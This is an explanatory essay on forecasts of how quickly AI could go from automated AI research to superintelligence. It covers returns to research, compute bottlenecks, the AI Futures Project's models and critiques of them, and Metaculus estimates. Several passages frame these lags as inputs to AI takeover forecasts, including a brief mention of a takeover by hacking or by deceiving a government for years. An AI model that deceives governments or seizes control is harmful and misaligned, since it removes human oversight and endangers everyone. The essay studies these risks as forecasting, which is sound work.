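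In a rough calculation, faster growth in effective compute brings AGI forward by about 13 years. When Davidson wrote, developers had already done a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude below his median requirement for AGI. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the average rate in his simplest calculation, they would close that gap in 23 years and reach AGI around 2046. If software efficiency triples and training compute grows at least fourfold each year, effective compute grows by slightly more than one order of magnitude a year, and they would close the gap by about 2033.

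This is much cruder than running the full model. One weakness is that training compute has grown so fast partly because developers have been using a rising share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. The 10³⁶ FLOP requirement is also a guess. Still, a reader who takes 2043 or 2045 from the original model and adds a modern estimate of the lag is combining inputs from different periods.

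### The returns parameter

In Davidson's 2023 model, spending grows while hardware and software improve. His later work holds the number of chips fixed to isolate the software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that such an explosion could produce extremely fast progress once AI can do all the research itself.

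Two forces compete in this loop. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But as researchers find the easy improvements, the remaining ones become harder to find, which slows it down. The returns parameter, r, measures which force is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. (The AI Futures Model uses a different parameter, called b.)

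Suppose AI does all the research, twice as much research effort produces results twice as fast, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort that existing chips can supply. If r is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but research effort has also doubled, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much research as the last, so the time falls to 1.41 ÷ 2, or 71% of what it was. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the previous one.

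The table starts with a doubling that takes one month, which is roughly what a tenfold speed-up of Davidson's annual doubling would give.

| r | Time for the first four doublings (months) | Total for 11 doublings | Total for 36 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 | 6.6 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11 months | 3 years |
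| 0.7 | 1, 1.35, 1.81, 2.44 | 6 years | over 10,000 years |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time stays below a fixed limit no matter how many doublings there are. This can't continue forever in reality, because software must eventually reach some maximum efficiency. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but even at 0.7 the first developer could get four doublings, a sixteenfold improvement, in less than seven months.

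In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of progress, according to work that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even when ideas get harder to find, r can be above 1 if the difficulty rises slowly enough. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on AI algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But that evidence comes from a period when human researchers, chips and training runs were all growing together, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from research effort alone.

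### How big the explosion might be

A forecaster who knows that r is above 1 can infer that progress would accelerate, but not how far it would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden combine r with two other inputs: how much faster software improves once AI has fully automated the research (the initial speed-up), and how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits. They draw values for all three from wide ranges, simulate the result many times and count how often progress passes a given threshold.

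They estimate a roughly 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, when both software and computing power were improving, but during the explosion all the progress has to come from software.

The table above helps explain why the two probabilities are so far apart. If effective compute has recently grown about twelvefold a year, three years of progress is around 11 doublings and ten years is around 36. With a first doubling of one month, an r of 1 is enough to fit three years of progress into one year. Ten years of progress needs a higher r and enough room for software to become tens of billions of times more efficient on the same chips. Many simulated explosions would presumably run out of possible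 improvements before reaching that level.

The distance to those limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by interviewing people about how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the estimates. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the authors granted that it would be fair to use a much wider range, which would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. The 20% is therefore not a firm upper estimate of how likely a dramatic explosion is.

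To turn these probabilities into a takeoff lag, a forecaster has to estimate how many years of ordinary progress separate AGI from superintelligence. A forecaster who estimates three years could put the chance of a lag under a year at about 60%, while one who estimates more than ten would have to put it at 20% or less. The calculation starts when AI can do all AI research, which could happen before or after AI matches people at other cognitive work.

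A single measure of software progress also omits a distinction that matters before full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI researchers cheaper to run from those that let AI do research tasks that previously needed humans. In its model, the tasks are complements, so a shortage of one kind limits overall research progress. A developer that makes its AIs a thousand times cheaper to run may gain little if people still have to choose the experiments.

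### Experiments need chips

Even if AI can do all of a researcher's thinking, it faces the same limit as Karnofsky's copies, which run on the same chips needed for the experiments that test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million researchers but no additional computers, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input (here, cognitive labour) can make up for a shortage of another (research compute). If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can raise research output indefinitely. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research output, however much labour there is.

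The ceiling can be low or very high. The table uses the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights at the start and compute held fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times as much labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2.58 | 330 times | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number for AI research. They show that with an elasticity above 1, an explosion occurs if r is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, it occurs only if ideas become so much easier to find that progress would explode even with a constant human workforce, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

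Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest computing can do some of people's work. With this approach, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would be easily high enough to allow an explosion.

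They then redefined the compute input as the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the scale of the best current models. Researchers may need to test ideas at that scale because an improvement that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Over the decade, models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

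The two estimates differ because a unit of raw computing became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. The same spending decisions look like substitution when compared with the price of raw computing, and like dependence when compared with the price of a frontier experiment.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments each company can run never changes in their data, and all the variation in experiments per employee comes from the number of employees. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's spending which suggests that about 90% of its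 research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both.

The optimistic estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold that determines whether compute imposes a ceiling. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

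Those who expect an explosion have several replies. Before these estimates appeared, Eth and Davidson considered the compute that experiments need and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, and concluded that both had possible workarounds. A developer could, for instance, use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Better researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second model. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a frontier model from an experiment a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would need. Their pessimistic result assumes that AI would be no better than people at making such predictions, but superhuman research taste might well make it better.

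A moderate bottleneck also allows a large burst of progress. With an elasticity of 0.9, limited compute prevents an endless explosion, but a thousandfold increase in labour still makes research 17 times faster. This burst could matter more to a takeover forecast than whether progress eventually stalls, since AI might reach a dangerous level before progress slowed much.

Sceptics also argue that progress could be limited by the chips that train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. If the best new algorithms help only at a larger scale, automated researchers could discover many of them and still have to wait for more chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more computing power. With a fixed number of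 chips, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

### Whether the loop is already closing

By 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for economists to start measuring the feedback loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

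Their estimate relies on three quantities. The first is r, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it both appear to have tripled each year. The second is how many points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency doubles, which their figures imply is about 4.5. The third is how much each point raises research productivity. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive for each point.

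The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. When the earlier model came out, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff surveyed for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that works out to about 9% a point, compounded. By this measure, AI contributes to its own improvement, but not enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

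Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains also built up over 16 points, they would come to 2% to 4% a point. Research also depends on more than people's speed. If labour accounts for a third of the research input and can partly make up for missing compute, making every researcher four times as productive speeds up research overall by a factor of about 1.6, or again about 3% a point.

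The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort is still only tripling, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%. The 9% figure would then be above the threshold, but the more cautious figures would not. However, OpenAI reported that coding by its own AI systems used a hundred times more of its research compute than six months earlier. This suggests that research effort has recently been growing faster than assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

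An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising, so their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

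Other measurements from the AI companies show that AI is doing more research work, but they are difficult to convert into research speed. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but extra code doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally more discoveries. Anthropic also compared AI with human researchers at making research decisions. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to measuring research taste, the skill that would matter most once coding takes little effort. In both cases, Anthropic was assessing its own product.

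The evidence from benchmarks is mixed. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show that AI generally beats people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solves complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such unevenness could produce a growth spurt that later fades. If AI rapidly improves one part of training while another stays the same, the unchanged part makes up a growing share of the total cost. For example, if one part accounts for half of the cost, making it a thousand times cheaper only cuts the total by about half.

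AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at everything else. Optimising code gives quick, clear feedback, but strategy, persuasion and organising people do not. A software explosion confined to easily checked tasks might produce a superhuman programmer and mathematician well before it produced superintelligence. That might be enough for a takeover that relied mainly on hacking. A takeover that required deceiving a government for years would need broader abilities, and one that required a robot workforce would also have to wait for factories to build the robots.

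The overall pace of AI progress may not reveal when AI self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, if money and chips are driving it.

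## The AI Futures Project's chain of milestones from automated coding to superintelligence

Davidson's models estimate how many years of ordinary AI progress could fit into one year, but a forecaster still has to guess how many such years separate AGI from superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates that distance by dividing the route from automated coding to superintelligence into milestones and working out how long AI development will take to get from each one to the next. A simple version of this calculation, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, gave a median of about one year for the whole route. In December the project replaced it with a simulation, which gives such a fast takeoff a lower probability. Lifland's median, after he adds his own judgement, is still only about two years.

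### The 2025 forecast

The simple version appears in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). It starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of a company's best programmer 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using only 5% of its computing power. The forecast assumes that this AI arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, and that the company gets no more computing power for training afterwards.

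For each gap between milestones, the AI Futures Project estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without the new AI's help, and how much AI speeds up research at the start and end of the gap. They then calculated the lag by dividing the human time by a speed-up that grows across the gap.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Time with AI's help |
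|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and cheaper | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than any human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | | |

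The gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher shows how the method works. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be as good as the best researchers, or very close, leaving no gap. Otherwise, it might lack skills that need new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. Learning those skills might also require much more computing power or the solution to an open scientific problem, and they guessed about five years for each. Combining the cases gave a median of four years if there is a gap.

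With a constant speed-up of 5, four years of human work would take 0.8 years. The speed-up instead rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, so the calculation becomes

lag = (4 ÷ 5) × (1 − 1/5) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years

The first year's worth of human work takes about two months, and the last about 18 days. The published median is 0.3 years rather than 0.4 because it includes the 15% chance of no gap. The 90th percentile is 0.95 years.

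The estimates for the later gaps depend on a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI reaches the level of a median company researcher after about 10 years' worth of human research, and the level of the best one after 5 more. That jump multiplies the total research by 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is, by definition, two more jumps of the same size ahead, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to almost 34, which takes about 19 more years' worth of human research.

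If the initial jump took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years for the next gap, triple the original estimate. Uncertainty therefore grows quickly along the chain. For the last gap, the 80% range for human-only time is 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% range for the date of superintelligence is June 2027 to some time after 2100, so the median of about one year is very uncertain.

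The speed-ups are also guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, since people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. They tried three methods of estimating the speed-up from a superhuman researcher. Multiplying together all the ways it might help gave a factor of 417, which they thought was too high. The other two methods, based on small surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. Using 417 would have shortened the gap in the worked example from about 0.4 to 0.18 years. The effect is modest because most of the time passes early in the gap, when AI is still helping relatively little.

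Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their combined medians were 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher and one year from there to superintelligent researcher, compared with 0.3 years for each step in the main forecast.

One objection, known as Amdahl's law, is that the tasks AI can't accelerate will limit the overall pace of research, as they do in Davidson's models. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also change which research people do. An AI that picked experiments twice as informative would double the pace of progress, even if it didn't make experiments run any faster. The reply is sound, but it makes the forecast depend on AI becoming far better than people at choosing experiments, and there was almost no data on this in 2025.

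### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaces the separate gap estimates with one simulation of a leading AI company. The company's chips, staff and software change over time, and the same equations apply from the present to superintelligence.

The first stage ends with the automated coder, a level the project says AI has reached when a company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which had to replace a hypothetical workforce of more numerous, faster human coders, so a lag measured from the automated coder should be somewhat longer.

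The original version of the model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. The model relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, because growth in chips and staff will probably slow while AI increasingly speeds up research.

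The project expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, but steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. Lifland also told AXRP that going from a hundred-year task to a 500-year task probably takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because both long tasks require the same abilities to plan and correct mistakes.

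In the next stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human at the company. The result is a superhuman AI researcher that makes all the human researchers obsolete. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding accelerates research, how good the automated coder's taste already is, and how fast that taste improves.

The final stage covers self-improvement after AI has taken over all the research. The simulation passes the superintelligent researcher and TED-AI milestones before superintelligence, and continues until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Some runs take only months to get from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence. In others, self-improvement peters out, and AI can't reach superintelligence until the company has more computing power.

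Each simulation run draws one set of values for the uncertain parameters and uses it for all three stages, so it produces both an arrival date for the automated coder and the corresponding lag.

### What b measures

Research taste matters so much in this model because a shortage of chips for experiments soon limits how much automated coding can speed up research. Lifland recalled that even infinite coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster if taste and computing power stayed the same. An AI with five times better taste would get five times as much useful research from each unit of computing power spent on experiments.

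The project therefore considers whether improvements in taste could drive an explosion without more chips or better coding, which it calls a taste-only singularity. Whether this happens depends on two quantities, M and beta (β). M is how many factors of ten better taste adds to research effort when software becomes ten times more efficient. β is how many factors of ten total past research must grow by to produce that tenfold gain. If M is larger than β, taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

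The parameter b expresses the result as a ratio. It is the time that research speed takes to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took:

b = 2^(β/M − 1)

If b is below 1, research taste alone is enough for an explosion. In the median case, β is about 1.27 times M, so b is 2^0.27, or about 1.2, and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. This corresponds to about 0.79 for Davidson's r. The 2025 forecast had implied a b of about 0.7.

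A b above 1 doesn't by itself make the lag long, just as an r below 1 doesn't in Davidson's models. If research speed takes two months to double the first time, six doublings take about six months when b is 0.7, a year when b is 1 and 20 months when b is 1.2.

The project estimates b from how quickly ideas get harder to find and from two quantities related to research taste. The first is how much more the best researcher at an AI company gets out of each experiment than the median researcher does, which the project takes mostly from surveys. The second is how fast AI moves through that human range as effective compute grows. The project had no direct measurements of this speed, so it looked at how fast AI had passed through the human range at other skills. The resulting estimate of AI's speed accounts for most of the change from the 2025 forecast's b of 0.7. Lifland told AXRP that essentially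 nobody had publicly studied how AI's research taste improves, although it is the most important input to whether an explosion would be fast.

### The results and the judgement added to them

With Lifland's parameters, b is below 1 in 38% of simulations, which means improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate. In 17%, b is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as in the 2025 forecast. Full takeoffs are faster than b alone would imply, because the simulated company also gets more chips and better automated coding. The model gives a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years.

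Lifland then adjusts these figures by judgement, raising the chance of a takeoff within one year from 26% to 30% and within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason, which is also Halstead's reason for capping long lags, is that the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than better software does, so they affect slow takeoffs more than fast ones. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer chips. He thinks unknown errors in the model probably make its predicted takeoff too fast, but that this effect is weaker.

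The model gives less than a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the automated coder, so its median lag is more than three years. The median Lifland gave AXRP is shorter, at two years, because he adjusted the model's result using his own judgement.

Lifland also moves the median arrival of the automated coder later, from late 2030 in the December model to mid 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. This partly offsets his shorter lag in a forecast of when superintelligence arrives, so a forecaster who accepts only one of the two adjustments will get a noticeably different date.

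Kokotajlo also shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He said the model was the best one available for an intelligence explosion, but he didn't trust its arrival dates that much and trusted its takeoff speeds even less. He thought that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about particular parameters. If so, the distribution of simulated lags understates the real uncertainty, because all the simulations use the same equations.

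### Why early arrival goes with a short lag

Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below the 2025 forecast's median value, compared with 17% of all simulations. A lower b is more explosive.

The project gives two reasons why runs that automate coding sooner also tend to move faster afterwards. First, some parameters make AI's help with research more valuable both before and after it has automated coding, so a run with favourable values goes fast throughout. This follows from the structure of the model. Second, the project assumes that if AI's coding improves quickly with more effective compute, its research taste probably does too. The two skills could turn out to be less closely related, for example if coding improves quickly because it is easy to check and taste doesn't because it is hard to check.

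Slowing growth in computing power probably strengthens the link. In the model's forecasts, the supply of chips grows more slowly in the 2030s and beyond, as companies run into limits on investment and production. A company that automates coding in 2045 would therefore get much less help from new chips in the next stages, and have to rely more on software, than one that does so in 2028, when computing power is still growing rapidly.

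Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. If AI takes a long time to reach the critical thresholds, the world will have accumulated an enormous number of chips by then. The methods that finally work will probably use those chips very inefficiently, so the AI could find large improvements quickly. On this view, takeoff after a late arrival should be extremely fast.

Which side is right depends on why AI arrives late. Lifland's case for the correlation holds if AI is late because each improvement needs a lot of research. If AI is late because researchers lacked one important idea while the supply of chips grew, progress could be sudden once someone has that idea. A forecaster who finds both explanations plausible should expect a weaker correlation than the model's, and possibly a negative one in the scenarios where AI arrives latest.

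### titotal's critique of the arrival forecast

The best-known criticism of the project's modelling is by the pseudonymous writer titotal and concerns AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of titotal's main objections was to the assumption that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. In that model, Lifland gave 45% probability to such growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster-than-exponential case, he assumed that each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

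The assumption that each doubling takes 90% as long as the last nearly determines the answer. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first, so with an initial doubling time of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whatever it is today. An AI that can do 15-minute tasks would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 37 months, and one that can only do tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second would get there in about 50. Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the result by only about a year, compared with about 15 years under steady exponential growth.

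Replying on AXRP, Lifland said that titotal had made some good points, which led to changes in the model, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. But he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general, and he still defends faster-than-exponential growth. The newer model assigns such growth a probability of about 90%, twice as much as before, but uses a wide range of possible strengths instead of the single value of 0.9.

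The larger corrections concerned AI's contribution to research before it automates coding. The 2025 timelines model assumed that if AI doubles the productivity of software research, software keeps improving twice as fast indefinitely, but faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The model also had a bug in how it calculated the speed-up from present-day AI to the superhuman coder. With median parameters, the December model moved the superhuman coder's arrival from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two of those five years to the smaller effect of AI's help. Most of the rest comes from slower growth in chips and staff, from counting the computing power that experiments need, and from new estimates of other parameters.

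These errors mattered less for the lag. *Takeoff Forecast* separately estimates how long people would need to cross each gap, starting from the knowledge they would have at that point. Its estimates for the later gaps already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. So a reader who rejects the 2027 arrival date because of titotal's critique still needs a different argument to reject the one-year lag.

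### METR's simpler model

In the February 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR criticized the sensitivity of the December AI Futures Model. He pointed out that changing one of its 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate it precisely, even though METR produces the measurements.

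Lifland agreed on AXRP that changing the parameter significantly can have a large effect, and gave this as a reason for his wide range of dates. Less extreme changes have a smaller effect. Kokotajlo calculated in December that assuming exponential growth would delay the automated coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon instead kept doubling about every four months, as it had recently, exponential growth would put the automated coder in 2030.

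Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, so automation multiplies their productivity by 1 ÷ (1 − f). If AI can do half the tasks, people work twice as fast, and at 99% they work 100 times as fast. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. With that assumption, the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, close to Lifland's December median for the automated coder.

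The model predicts that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even without full automation or superhuman research taste. Kwa argues that this would make AI extremely powerful even without an explosion. That is a reason to doubt that a b above 1 would keep the world safe for decades. Kwa says the work took about 15 hours and the parameters are educated guesses. The model's results roughly match those of the larger model, which is reassuring about the structure of the forecast, but both models use similar assumptions about chips and algorithms.

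### The August 2026 update

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged huge weaknesses in its reliance on time horizons. It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project now also estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. It gives coding uplift the most weight.

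A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, his rough lower bound, it would take about 8.9 doublings, and the date would move to spring 2030. This method is much less sensitive to its inputs than the time horizon method, but it needs a reliable measure of uplift. Kokotajlo's figures draw partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, and he agrees that their results are probably too high.

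All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method, and the project says it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Kokotajlo also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, and the project thinks progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid 2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

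The resulting forecasts were slightly earlier than those in April. Kokotajlo adopted the model's distribution for the automated coder but moved it one month earlier. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

Some of the update's changes lengthen the lag and others shorten it. The model now simulates the time a company needs to train a new AI with each set of software improvements, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste, pointed to a faster takeoff. They suggested that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the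 best researcher's advantage over the median one from 3.7 to 4 times.

Even small revisions matter here because b was already close to 1. M should be roughly proportional to the speed at which taste improves and to the logarithm of the best researcher's advantage. If everything else has stayed as it was in December, Lifland's changes lower the median b from 1.2 to about 1.07. Using Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 for the speed of improvement in the same calculation gives a b of about 0.9, which is low enough for an explosion from taste alone. This rough calculation leaves out the new training delays, but it shows that two members of the project can land on opposite sides of the threshold because they disagree about one poorly measured number.

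### Where the model stops

The model ends with superintelligence and does not simulate a takeover. The simulation mainly tracks AI's ability to do AI research, so even its date for superintelligence depends on a conversion from research ability to general ability, which the project describes as very rough. An AI counts as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. To count as superintelligence, it must do those jobs far better than the best human. Neither test measures whether the AI controls factories, weapons or governments.

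A forecaster who uses the model's lag to predict takeover therefore assumes that superintelligence is both necessary and sufficient for it. If Karnofsky is right that a large population of human-level AIs would be enough, the lag should end earlier. Ending it at TED-AI would shorten Lifland's median lag after the automated coder from two years to about one and a quarter. If AI also needs its own industrial base, the forecaster has to add the time to build one.

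## Forecasting crowds and expert surveys on the time from AGI to superintelligence

Lifland's two-year lag is one person's adjustment of one model, but several organisations have asked large groups of people how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The typical answer is under three years on the forecasting website Metaculus, but closer to two decades among AI researchers. The two groups do disagree, but part of the gap arises because they were asked about different starting and ending milestones.

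### Metaculus's two lag questions

On Metaculus, anyone can post a probability for a future event, revise it and receive a score once the outcome is known. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the user casens asked how many months would separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI.

Metaculus defines weak AGI by four tests that a single system must be able to pass, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

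- a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- a score at the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam;
- learning and completing the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

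The lag ends when an AI can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Examples include making Nobel-worthy discoveries, designing AI, playing physical sports, cooking and serving food. The AI may use other systems it designs to do these tasks, such as football-playing robots. It doesn't need every skill in advance, as long as it could learn or invent any given one in less than seven days with ordinary access to the internet and computing power.

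This endpoint includes physical work but only requires AI to match the best humans, so it is closer to TED-AI with access to robots than to the AI Futures Project's superintelligence.

An older question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), also starts from weak AGI but ends with a "superintelligent oracle". In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions and does not act in the world. The table shows how the forecasts for both questions have changed.

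| Lag from weak AGI to | Date of forecast | Median (months) | Middle half of the distribution (months) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | November 2024 | 42 | 12 to 142 | 283 |
| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 30 | 8 to 120 | 320 |
| Superintelligent AI | October 2025 | 33 | 9 to 135 | 332 |
| Superintelligent oracle | Early 2025 | 19 | 5 to 98 | 233 |
| Superintelligent oracle | October 2025 | 22 | 5 to 159 | 240 |

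The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters are. In October 2025 they gave a 25% chance that superintelligent AI would follow weak AGI within about nine months, and a 25% chance that it would take more than eleven years. In July, Metaculus showed a 12% probability of a lag longer than 50 years. Forecasters gave about a 1% chance of a lag shorter than a day.

The forecasts for the two questions are not fully consistent. An AI that can do anything the best humans can do should also be able to answer questions, so an oracle ought to come first or at the same time. The medians follow this order, but the upper quartile in October was 159 months for the oracle and only 135 for the superintelligent AI. Different people answered the two questions, and probably few checked one answer against the other.

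### A takeover date of May 2031

In July 2026, Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was August 2028. Adding the median lag of 33 months, as forecast in October 2025, gives May 2031 for superintelligence.

In November 2024, forecasters expected weak AGI in October 2027, and casens' question had a median lag of 42 months, which together give a date of April 2031 for superintelligence. In October 2025, they expected weak AGI in September 2027, and the median lag was nine months shorter, at 33 months, which gives June 2030.

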